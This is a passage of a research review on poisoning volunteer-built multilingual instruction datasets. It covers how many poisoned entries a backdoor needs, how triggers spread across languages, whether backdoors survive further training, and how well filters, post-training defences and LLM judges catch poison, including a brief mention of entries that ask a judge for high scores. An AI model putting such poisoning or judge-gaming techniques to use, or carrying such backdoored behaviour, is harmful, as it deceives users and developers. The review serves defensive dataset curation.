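The effect depends on the trigger being absent from the clean data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all entries, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The clean entries also have to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the rate to 0%, but replacing half only weakened the effect.

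Adding enough clean entries can still defeat a small attack. Models trained on 500 poisoned entries gave up to 24% of their answers in German when the data also included 25,000 clean entries, but at most 2% when it included 200,000. The minimum number of poisoned entries needed also depends on the batch size, the number of entries the model processes before each update.

Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets they built for the purpose. Most of the experiments used a single name as the trigger. In the bird experiment, a language model graded the answers, and the researchers found its grading lenient. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in large models or in a dataset as varied as Aya.

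The number lists are a poor model of an attack on a volunteer project. Reviewers would probably reject thousands of bare lists, and for subliminal learning to work, the attacker would have to guess which model a developer will later train. The bird names are more realistic, since volunteers write short factual answers. But the 600 poisoned entries are over seven times the total number of entries Aya has in Kurdish.

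The experiments affect how an organiser should investigate a suspicious contributor. Training a small model on that person's entries alone might not reveal a backdoor, even if those entries create one in the full dataset. The earlier comparison between models trained with and without the suspect entries is a better test if both models are also trained on the rest of the dataset.

Souly and colleagues found near-constant counts, but their fine-tuning datasets always included clean entries that contrasted with the poison. In the experiment on harmful requests, for instance, each dataset had as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned entries. Their fine-tuning experiments therefore did not show what happens without that contrast, which may explain the apparent conflict with these results.

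### What an attacker cannot control

Contributors to a public dataset rarely know what else a developer will train on, or with what settings. The number of clean entries may matter little, but the training settings matter a great deal. One important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. When Souly and colleagues lowered it from the highest to the lowest value they used for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned entries needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

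In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), researchers trained 36 pairs of models on poisoned data, using a higher learning rate for one model in each pair. They counted an attack as successful if it reached 60%. All 16 successes came from models with the higher rate, though in half of the pairs the researchers could not confirm that the other random settings matched.

The number of training passes through the data also matters. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues with 100 mislabelled entries, the attack's success rate rose from 21.4% after two passes to 92.8% after ten. Stopping after two passes lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Developers who repeat volunteer data, as Üstün and colleagues did with Aya, may therefore strengthen the effect of any poison in it.

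Neither an attacker nor a project can therefore be sure how many poisoned entries an attack needs. An attacker who doesn't know the settings can submit more entries to compensate. Some developers' choices, such as the Olmo 3 team's decision to discard volunteers' completions, would defeat many of these attacks however many entries the attacker submits.

High success rates in the laboratory don't mean that many users would be affected. Researchers put the trigger into every test question, while real users might include it once in a million conversations. The difference is smaller if the trigger is something people often ask about, such as a politician. The fine-tuning experiments were also mostly or entirely in English, so they don't show whether poison in one language affects answers in another.

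### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers often train a model further after instruction tuning, and in some experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training weakened the backdoor. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama 3.1's fine-tuning, then continued with harmless instruction data. The attack success rate was close to zero by the time the model had seen about 100,000 clean entries. Clean pretraining also weakened a backdoor in another model, but more slowly.

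Corrective examples worked faster. For a GPT-3.5 model with the German backdoor, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly reduced the attack's success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. But these examples targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know an attacker has taught the model to switch to German has no reason to write them.

Xu, Ma and colleagues got a much less reassuring result with their altered instructions. They poisoned a model on one dataset and then trained it further on another, and the attack still succeeded in 73.9% to 100% of tests, depending on the pair of datasets. Souly and colleagues used different models, attacks and amounts of later training, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

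Xu and colleagues also found that earlier safety training offers some protection. The same kind of attack succeeded 83.3% to 96.5% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without training on human feedback, and 45.6% to 76.3% of the time on the version with it. This doesn't show that training on human feedback would remove a backdoor that was already there.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned pretraining data and turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer, with a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command. After pretraining, the models went through three further stages with clean data: instruction tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards completing tasks.

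The backdoor survived all three. In the largest model, one kind of trigger produced the harmful command for 92.7% of test requests and another for 10.5%. These figures are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted the request as a success if any attempt was harmful. The success rate per attempt behind the 92.7% figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%.

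The attack also used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, which is far more than a volunteer could submit. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective kind of trigger, the harmful command appeared for 1.4% of requests. This shows that clean training doesn't always remove every trace of a backdoor, but it is weak evidence of what 50 or 100 poisoned entries would do in an instruction dataset.

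How the attacker builds a backdoor can also affect whether it survives, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). *Be Kind, Rewrite* states that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned during fine-tuning. But results from Souly and colleagues show that removal is sometimes possible, especially for someone who knows what the backdoor does.

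Later training is therefore an unreliable safeguard, and some models never get it. A small team that fine-tunes an open model on the few hundred entries available in its language may well release the model without further training.

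## Whether poison in one language affects others

Suppose someone adds the recipes that end with the weather to a dataset's Sindhi entries, which nobody else checks. A developer then trains a model on the whole dataset, which also includes thousands of clean English entries. If an English speaker asks the model a cooking question that mentions the invented village, will the answer end with the weather?

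If poison in one language affects others, every language in the dataset is only as safe as the one with the fewest reviewers. A model trained on poisoned Sindhi entries, for example, might carry over what it learned to other languages, or a developer might translate the entries and train on the copies.

### The TuBA experiments

In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can add entries in one or two languages, for instance by joining a collaborative annotation project. They fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 entries in each of six European and six Asian languages. In the simplest version of the attack, they poisoned 20% of one language's entries, or 1.7% of the whole training set. The trigger was a short sentence at the end of the request. They translated it into the language of each test request, so the model had to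 recognise its meaning and not just its wording.

The poisoned entries taught BLOOM to reply with a fixed hostile sentence, refuse a reasonable request, or begin its answer with a brand name. When only one language contained poisoned entries, the hostile reply appeared almost every time in that language but spread unevenly to others. Poisoning the Chinese data, for example, raised the attack's success rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese.

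Poisoning two languages worked better. The table shows the attack success rate in the ten clean languages after they poisoned Spanish and Indonesian.

| Language of the request | In BLOOM's pretraining data | Hostile reply | Refusal in English | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 95.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| French | Yes | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 96.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
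| Vietnamese | Yes | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Chinese | Yes | 92.3% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | No | 46.8% | 82.3% | 2.0% |
| German | No | 0.0% | 60.2% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | No | 8.0% | 34.3% | 1.8% |
| Thai | No | 0.5% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Korean | No | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.5% |

The backdoor worked on almost every request in the languages BLOOM had learned during pretraining. In the other five languages, the brand name hardly ever appeared, even though each had 5,000 clean entries in the fine-tuning data. An average over all the languages would hide this difference.

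The attack also worked with less poisoned data. With 250 poisoned entries in each of two languages, attempts to trigger English refusals succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, and attempts to trigger hostile replies succeeded more than 40% of the time. These averages include the two poisoned languages, which can contribute up to 17 percentage points. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on four multilingual benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

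### GPT-4o and the 99% figure

He and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, transfer depended heavily on which language they poisoned, but in GPT-4o it was nearly complete. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on French data with 20% poisoned entries, it refused triggered requests 99.5% of the time on average across the 12 languages, compared with 99.7% for Chinese data.

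In this setup, the French model was trained only on French and the Chinese model only on Chinese. Unlike a model trained on a multilingual volunteer dataset, neither was fine-tuned on clean entries in the languages where the backdoor later appeared. The BLOOM experiments, which included clean data in ten or eleven other languages, more closely resemble training on a dataset like Aya.

The study's most striking result, an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, comes from a different test. The researchers wrote each request in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and asked GPT-4o to answer in another language. The model gave its learned refusal in the requested language. The backdoor therefore still works when the language of the answer changes, but this result doesn't establish that speakers of those 26 languages would trigger it by writing in their own.

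### Why stronger models might be more susceptible

He et al. argue that a model becomes more vulnerable as it gets better at connecting the same meaning across languages, because the effects of harmful training data then spread as widely as those of good data. In their clearest example, a backdoor planted through poisoned Thai data succeeded in other languages 3.7% of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.0% of the time in GPT-4o. Size also mattered within the BLOOM family. For refusals in the language of the request, the average success rate was nearly twice as high in the 7.1-billion-parameter model as in the 560-million-parameter model.

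Xompero and Zanzotto (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, found a similar pattern with personal information that models had memorised. They extracted some of it with translated prompts, even where the training data might have contained only the English original. The share they recovered in other languages grew with the model's multilingual ability.

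However, general ability doesn't reliably predict how well the attack works. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beats the 7-billion-parameter Gemma on many benchmarks, but the attack was far less effective on it. In three of the attack scenarios, the average success rate across the 12 languages was 95% on Gemma. On Llama 3, the average was under 12% for the hostile reply and for English refusals, even with the poisoned languages included. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted only English answers, while Llama 3 tended to produce the hostile reply or the refusal in the language of the request. After the researchers counted those answers, the attack was still less effective on Llama 3 than on the other models.

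### A study with less consistent transfer

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, found strong transfer between languages in one model and very little in two others. They trained models to sort sentences into four levels of toxicity in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. They added a trigger to neutral sentences in one language at a time and labelled those sentences as toxic. They poisoned 600, 800 or 1,000 sentences (2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of the training data).

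The paper's averages include the poisoned language, which makes transfer look stronger than it was. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the published average at the middle level of poisoning is 18.38%, but the average for the other five languages is about 11%. The table shows the poisoned language separately from the others for attacks that used a rare letter combination as the trigger.

| Model | Poisoned language (3.3% poison) | Other languages (2.5% poison) | Other languages (3.3% poison) | Other languages (4.2% poison) |
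|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98% | 58% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 4% | 11% | 9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Oddly, transfer in Gemma collapsed when the amount of poison rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, though the backdoor still worked 89% of the time in the poisoned languages. Beniwal and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of training passes, so different settings may explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a project can't assume that the largest attack will spread furthest.

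Aya Expanse's developers built it specifically to work across languages, but it showed almost no transfer of poison from one language to another. This counts against the idea that good multilingual models are the most exposed.

### What could explain the disagreement

A good part of the difference between the two studies' headline numbers comes from which models they tested. In both, Gemma was highly susceptible and a Llama 3 model was much less so. The near-perfect results come mainly from GPT-4o, which only *TUBA* tested. Neither study shows why Gemma is susceptible.

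The training method may also matter. For BLOOM, He and colleagues followed a recipe that updates all of a model's parameters. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. A smaller change to the model might affect fewer languages, but LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma showed strong transfer with it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded only 56% of the time in the poisoned language, so there was little effect to transfer to other languages. But with 4.2% poison, it succeeded 88% of the time in the poisoned language and still averaged only 9% in the others.

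The difference in task is a less convincing explanation. Choosing a toxicity label should transfer more easily than writing a refusal in another language, since the label is always the same English phrase.

The triggers also differ, and Beniwal and colleagues found less transfer with the one that ought to be easier to recognise. They mostly put the same string of letters into every language, rather than a translated sentence. When He and colleagues left their own trigger in English for all 12 languages, average success rose above 95% for the hostile reply, the English refusal and the brand name.

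Using an identical trigger string across languages helps an attacker only where people would write that string. Beniwal and colleagues' Gemma results for Hindi suggest that the trigger's script matters, although they conclude that it made little difference. After they poisoned the English data at 3.3%, the attack succeeded on 92.6% of Hindi sentences with the trigger in Latin letters, but on only 0.4% with its equivalent in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Most other figures in the two sets of results are identical, so it is unclear what changed between the tests. If the figures are right, the backdoor in Gemma depended on particular letters, and a Hindi speaker typing normally would rarely set it off.

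### Whether a low-resource language can be the source

Neither study poisoned a language like Sindhi or Kurdish. Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language that He and colleagues discuss, and they used it only for GPT-4o's answers to French and Chinese requests. Success was slightly lower there (95.7% and 88.7%). Beniwal and colleagues left low-resource languages to future work. Their closest case was Hindi, which the Aya project classes as high-resource. Hindi poison barely spread in Gemma. At the middle level of poisoning, the average success rate in the other languages was about 1%.

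Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested a case closer to the Sindhi example, but with translation models. They poisoned Malay-Javanese sentence pairs and checked whether a bad translation appeared when the model translated Indonesian into English. The poison made up less than 0.01% of about 99 million training pairs. The bad translation appeared for 13% to 20% of the test sentences that contained a trigger.

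The higher figures come from poisoned pairs that were in Indonesian and English but filed under Malay and Javanese. That is closer to mislabelling than to transfer between languages, and a standard language-identification filter removed about half of these pairs. Pairs that were mostly in Malay and Javanese gave a figure of about 13%. The filter caught few of them, and translation quality hardly changed.

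Malay and Indonesian share a script and many words, which probably helped the attack. When the researchers poisoned pairs of Tamil and Javanese sentences, using triggers in Tamil script, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time on translations from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never on translations from English into Indonesian. Javanese also has much more text available than most low-resource languages, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose this pair to simulate scarcity.

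For now, the languages with the fewest reviewers may be poor starting points for an attack because models perform poorly in them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results for Thai are consistent with this. But GPT-4o's results suggest that this protection could disappear as models improve, even if the number of reviewers stays the same. A large number of poisoned entries would also stand out in a very small language.

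### Shared representations

The usual explanation for transfer is that multilingual models share knowledge across languages instead of storing it separately for each one. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a common account in which a model converts the input into concepts that several languages share, works with those concepts, and converts the result into the output language. If training changes the middle step, the change can affect every language that uses it.

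Several experiments support this account. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models use consistent internal circuits for equivalent requests in different languages and that language-specific processing appears in later layers. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned separately on different language pairs and finds that they used the same neurons at almost the same relative rates in the middle and upper layers.

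The best evidence that behaviour trained in one language can carry over to others comes from a study of harmless training. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to prefer non-toxic text using only English examples. They gave each model toxic prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They traced the change to neurons that respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. The English training had made these neurons less active.

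The improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Across languages, it was larger where the model was better at matching English sentences with their translations. This fits the BLOOM results, in which the backdoor mostly failed to reach languages missing from the pretraining data. But according to the same paper, training models to refuse malicious requests had transferred poorly in earlier research, so shared neurons don't guarantee that every behaviour will spread.

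The evidence on backdoors themselves is weaker. He et al. plotted BLOOM's internal state at the end of each request containing the trigger. Requests in clean languages that activated the backdoor lay closer to the poisoned ones than requests that didn't. Shared representations would produce this pattern, but the plot shows only that closeness to the poisoned requests is correlated with activating the backdoor.

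Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for causes by replacing parts of models' internal activity. They studied three models with harmless backdoors, acquired in pretraining, that switch the output from English to French or German. In each case, they identified the ten components most important for the trigger and the ten most important for choosing the output language. The two lists shared three to six components, depending on the model and language, which is far more than chance would produce. The backdoors had reused existing parts of the models, though some overlap was likely because both tasks involve choosing a language. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

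### Tests on newer models

Gemma 7B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so their results may not carry over to current models. In the most direct replication from 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues repeated a simplified version of the brand-name experiment on three newer but much smaller Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 2,000 entries each in English, Chinese and French, and poisoned 200 of the English or Chinese ones. The brand did not appear in the other two languages in any of the 24 combinations they tested.

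This is weaker evidence against *TUBA* than it seems, because the English half of the test could hardly have found transfer. After English poisoning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced the brand in at most 1.0% of its answers to English requests, so there was almost no effect to transfer. The Chinese poison worked considerably better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is more informative. The researchers suggest that small models may connect languages less well.

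*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how hard effects across languages are to predict, even without poison. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, the models complied with four times as many harmful requests as before. The effect depended on the model, the training language and the test language. A developer who fine-tunes on Somali entries and tests only in English could therefore miss that the model has become more or less likely to comply with harmful requests.

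### When the language itself is the trigger

An attacker may want to confine poison to one language. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadLingual*, trained models to misbehave whenever a request was in a chosen language, such as German, and to answer normally in others. The language itself was the trigger, so there was no special word or phrase to find. In most cases, poisoning 5% of the data gave an attack success rate above 90% across 15 languages when the test used the same kind of task as the training.

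The basic attack was much less reliable on other tasks, with an average success rate of 37.61%. When the researchers trained a Llama model on one set of multiple-choice questions with French as the trigger, success ranged from about 6% to 74% on five other sets. A more elaborate training method improved the average, but it requires control over the training process. The attacker in this study has that control because they release a finished model, but a volunteer can only submit entries.

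A model could learn such a rule because it can tell languages apart even when it shares meanings across them. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) compared 28 pairs of languages in three models and found that the models represent different languages in largely separable ways, with some overlap between similar ones.

Some languages have a single active contributor, as Zulu and Sindhi do in Aya. If that contributor slipped the same political claim into many answers, a model could learn to repeat it whenever someone writes in that language. There would be no clean entries by other people to compare with, and developers who tested the model in English would see nothing wrong.

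### Faults that spread by copying

Translating entries can spread a fault to other languages even if the model does not transfer what it learns from one language to another. If a developer translates a poisoned Spanish entry into Korean, the model trains on poisoned Korean text.

The Aya Collection, which includes translations of 19 existing datasets into 101 languages, shows how large this multiplication can be. Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned those datasets, but if one had contained 20 of the recipes that end with the weather, translation would have added 2,020 more. Each language would have received only 20, too few for most random checks to reveal the pattern.

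Some faults survive translation better than others. A wrong date or a brand name usually will. A trigger that depends on exact spelling may change or disappear, especially when the translation uses another script. A trigger based on a topic is more likely to survive. In one experiment, He and colleagues used Google Translate to produce poisoned requests about a particular topic in Spanish and Indonesian, each answered with a refusal in the same language. The backdoor then worked on 92.5% of test requests in each language.

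Templates multiply faults in the same way. If a project translates one template into 50 languages and fills it with 1,000 articles in each, a misleading instruction in the original appears in 50,000 entries. Developers still use the method at scale. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, applies it to safety training in dozens of languages. For both translated templates and translated datasets, checking the source before translation takes the least work, because one correction there prevents every copy of the fault.

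## Automated checks in languages few reviewers read

Software can process every entry in a dataset, including those in languages that only their author can read. Projects usually run the fastest checks first, so that slower ones have less text to process. Most checks score each entry, and someone must then decide which scores are bad enough to act on. That decision is hardest in the languages that most need automated checks, because few people can tell whether a flagged entry is faulty.

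### Language identification

A language identifier estimates how likely a text is to be in each language it supports, usually from short sequences of letters. A project can run it separately on the prompt and the completion and compare the results with the contributor's label. This catches errors such as English text labeled as Somali.

Most errors by automatic language identifiers involve languages that look alike or that were scarce in the training data. In mC4, a web collection sorted with such an identifier, Kreutzer and colleagues found that 16.0% of lines were in the wrong language, counting each audited language equally. A volunteer dataset should have fewer mislabeled lines, because its contributors choose the labels and it isn't dominated by English web pages. But in the translation experiment described earlier, a standard filter missed about half of the poisoned Indonesian and English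 pairs filed under Malay and Javanese.

Suppose 2,000 entries are labelled Zulu, but 20 of them are in Xhosa. A language identifier correctly labels 70% of the Xhosa entries and mislabels 5% of the Zulu ones as Xhosa. It therefore flags 14 mislabelled entries and 99 good ones. A Zulu reader could sort through these 113 entries in an afternoon. An organiser without one can only delete them all, losing 5% of the good data, or keep them all.

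Strict cut-offs make this worse. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of African-language translation, kept English and French source sentences only if the identifier was more than 99% confident. That works for English and French because they have huge amounts of text. In Zarma, the same rule could discard many good entries, especially short ones or those with French loanwords. No cut-off helps against a poisoned entry in fluent Sindhi, because the entry is in the right language.

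### Duplicates and repeated phrases

An exact-duplicate check computes a short fingerprint of each entry and looks for matches. To find near-duplicates, a program can break entries into overlapping three-word fragments, then divide the number of fragments two entries share by the number of distinct fragments across the pair. If each entry has 20 fragments and they share 15, the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. This method catches resubmitted and lightly edited text. It works less well in languages that build long words from many suffixes, or where spelling is inconsistent, because a change to one suffix or spelling can alter three fragments. Comparing runs of letters instead of words reduces the problem.

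Counting phrases that recur across otherwise different entries is more useful against poison, and it doesn't require reading the language. In the simplest attack by He and colleagues, 1,000 of a language's 5,000 requests ended with the same sentence and had the same hostile reply, so a count would have exposed them. When the attack used separately worded refusals, the answers would have looked varied, but a count would still have found the repeated sentence in the requests. A count may miss an attack triggered by a topic, because the entries may not share a phrase.

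Checks that compare whole entries can also miss repetition in the answers. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with obsolete bird names, 600 poisoned entries drew on only 208 names. Each answer appeared about three times on average, but the requests differed in wording, so the entries were not duplicates. Short factual answers, greetings and proverbs repeat in honest data too. Comparing contributors helps to tell a common phrase from a suspicious one, but that is impossible in a language with a single contributor.

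### Perplexity and training loss

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp[(1/T) Σₜ −log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)]

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. High perplexity can point to broken characters, scrambled words or text in another language.

Perplexity also depends on how the model divides words into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 100-byte text into 50 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 25 tokens and has a perplexity of 16. Both need 100 bits to encode the text, so they predict it equally well. For this reason, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, also reports bits per byte, which would be 1 for both models in this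 example. It cites perplexities for the related language Tatar that range from 2.91 for a fine-tuned GPT-2 model to 5.44 for the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. A perplexity cut-off chosen for one model or language therefore can't be reused for another.

A filter based on bits per byte is still unreliable when the model handles the language poorly. Such a model assigns low probability to dialect words, proverbs and local names, so the filter may remove the material that only volunteers could have supplied. It may also keep poisoned examples that are fluent. In the experiment on open-ended requests described earlier, the poisoned refusals had lower perplexity than the answers they replaced.

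A training-loss filter removes the entries whose answers a model still predicts worst after training on the same dataset. Wan and colleagues tested this with 100 mislabelled entries in a training set of about 5,000. How much data they would have to remove to catch half the poison depended heavily on how long they had trained the model.

| When they measured the loss | Training data removed to catch half the poison |
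|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

At the best of these points, the filter removes about 265 clean entries along with 50 poisoned ones. After six passes, the filter does slightly worse than deleting entries at random, because the model has learned the poisoned entries too. An organiser who doesn't know which entries are poisoned can't tell which point is best.

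Wan and colleagues then removed the worst 6.3% and retrained the model. It still misclassified 35.2% of the test texts containing the trigger, down from 92.8% in the original attack, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. Stopping training early reduced these errors further but lowered accuracy more. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth brought the error rate on these texts down to 29.9%, but accuracy fell by 8.0%.

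The filter worked partly because the wrong labels were hard to predict, and Wan and colleagues report no filtering result for correctly labelled poison. The same filter could badly damage a multilingual dataset. Removing the worst 6.3% of Aya would delete about 12,900 entries, and languages the model handles poorly could lose almost all their entries. Ranking entries separately within each language would avoid this, removing only five of the 79 Kurdish entries.

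### Outliers among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An outlier check measures how far each entry's embedding lies from its neighbours and flags the most distant entries. It can find an advertisement among recipes or an answer unrelated to its question.

Checks based on embeddings work only if the model that computes the embeddings represents the language well. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests in African languages, tried to check professional translators' work with AfriCOMET, which is built on such a model, and found the scores unreliable for three languages missing from the model's training data. It cites an earlier test in Twi, a language of Ghana, in which the rank correlation between AfriCOMET's scores and human judgements was 0.060, meaning that the tool's ranking of translations was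 almost unrelated to the human ranking.

More human judgements can fix this, but they are expensive. In *SSA-COMET*, Li and colleagues trained an improved scorer on about 50,000 human judgements, with particularly large gains in Twi, Luo and Yoruba. For each language, they recruited two speakers and collected 6,600 judgements. If a volunteer project has only 2,000 entries in a language, two speakers would do more good by reading those entries directly.

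Even good embeddings may not reveal poisoned examples. Fifty recipes that each end with a remark about the weather lie close to ordinary recipes, so none is an outlier. A project could search for unusually tight groups instead, but an honest contributor who often writes about one subject would produce one too. Neither Wan and colleagues nor He and colleagues report testing embedding or duplicate checks on their poisoned training data, so it is unclear how much of it those checks would have caught.

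### Defences that act after training

He and colleagues tested four defences that do not alter the training data. ONION deletes words that make a user's request harder for a language model to predict. Clean fine-tuning trains the poisoned model further, here with two passes over 6,000 clean entries. BEEAR searches for changes in the model's internal activity that cause unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite them. CleanGen compares the model's word choices with those of a clean reference model and replaces suspicious words.

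The table shows the average attack success rate after the researchers poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data.

| Defence | Hostile reply | Refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The table overstates ONION's effect because ONION's averages leave out Chinese, where the undefended attack was very successful. Without Chinese, the undefended rate for the hostile reply is 58.8%, so ONION lowered it by only 7 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from English and French. The rate fell from 98.7% to 51.3% in French but stayed at 96.3% in Portuguese.

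CleanGen worked well, but it needs a clean reference model. When He and colleagues used a reference model with its own backdoor, that backdoor appeared in 55% to 61% of tests. They argue that a developer with a clean model would have little reason to train on doubtful data. This is slightly overstated, since a developer might want to improve a clean model that is weak in Sindhi. But such a model might be a poor reference for Sindhi, and the reference model in the successful experiment had been trained on a clean dataset.

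Defences also tend to be specific to one kind of attack. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues found that defences for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another.

### Translation into a language reviewers read

Machine translation lets far more people review an entry. If a project translates its 2,000 Sindhi entries into English, one person can read them all in about 17 hours, at half a minute each. That reader may spot wrong dates, brand names, odd refusals and unanswered questions, and could also notice the weather remarks, especially when reading one contributor's entries together. He et al. similarly translated every non-English answer into English before scoring it for refusals. However, most of the languages they tested have good translation systems.

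A reviewer who reads only an English translation can't judge the quality of the original language. Translation systems aim to produce fluent text, so a broken Zarma sentence may come out as correct English. The reviewer could then approve an entry that would teach a model bad Zarma. Reading a translation therefore checks only the content, and shouldn't count towards reviewer coverage.

Translation can also hide a trigger. The system may correct an unusual spelling, or translate the name of an invented village as a different ordinary word each time. The name would then disappear from the English text, although the weather remarks would probably remain.

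Finally, the translation system may introduce errors. As described earlier, paid annotators changed 41% to 86.5% of machine-translated prompts even in high-resource languages. Those prompts were translated from English, and translating into English is usually easier, but support for some languages is still poor. For *SSA-COMET*, Li and colleagues left out GPT-4o's translations into Ewe and Wolof because the model declined to translate more than half the time. Google Translate did not support Kikuyu at the time of the study. An outsider who finds a wrong date in a translation should therefore check the original before blaming the contributor. This is easy if the original uses familiar numerals, but otherwise it requires someone who knows the language.

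### Language models as judges

A language model acting as a judge receives an entry and a scoring guide, and returns a score or a verdict. It can check whether an answer is true and responds to the question, which simpler filters can't. A contributor can try to exploit the judge by including a request for a high score in the entry.

Researchers often trust LLM judges without testing them in the language being evaluated. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used these judges in multilingual work. In 23 papers, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Eight papers had no such comparison, including three on low-resource languages.

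The survey cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu of how consistent model judges were across 25 languages. Average agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved agreement. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, so 0.3 may overstate how accurate these models are.

How closely automated ratings match those of native speakers varies widely by language. In the Bashkir study, three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three native speakers rated generated texts. The speakers agreed with one another fairly well, but the models' grammar scores correlated with theirs at only 0.462. For whether the language was correct, the correlation was 0.162, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100 texts.

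In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested five newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. They asked 19 members of five African communities to score illustrated stories for cultural fit from 0 to 100, and gave the judges the same scale. The stories were in English or Portuguese, so the study did not test whether the judges can read Luo or Hausa.

| Language or community | Judges | What they judged | Match with native speakers or community members |
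|---|---|---|---|
| Bashkir | Three open models (7–8B) | Grammar | Correlation 0.462 |
| Bashkir | Three open models (7–8B) | Coherence | Correlation 0.334 |
| Bashkir | Three open models (7–8B) | Language correctness | Correlation 0.162, not significant |
| Luo | GPT-5.5 and four others | Cultural fit | Correlation 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | GPT-5.5 and four others | Cultural fit | Correlation 0.67–0.80 |
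| AmaXhosa | GPT-5.5 and four others | Cultural fit | No significant correlation |
| Xichangana | GPT-5.5 and four others | Cultural fit | Scores 35–45 points too high |

A judge can also be too harsh. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave language-teaching answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, with larger differences in Yoruba and Zulu. A project therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting scores by the same amount in every language. A cut-off of 70 could let through a Xichangana story that community members would score at 30.

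Newer models probably make better judges, but these studies don't show by how much, because they used different tasks. In *SSA-COMET*, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at scoring translations than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but their own much smaller trained scorer did about as well as Gemini. Stronger models have come out since these tests, but a project that wants to use one still has to try it in each language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing the prompting strategy in each language as well.

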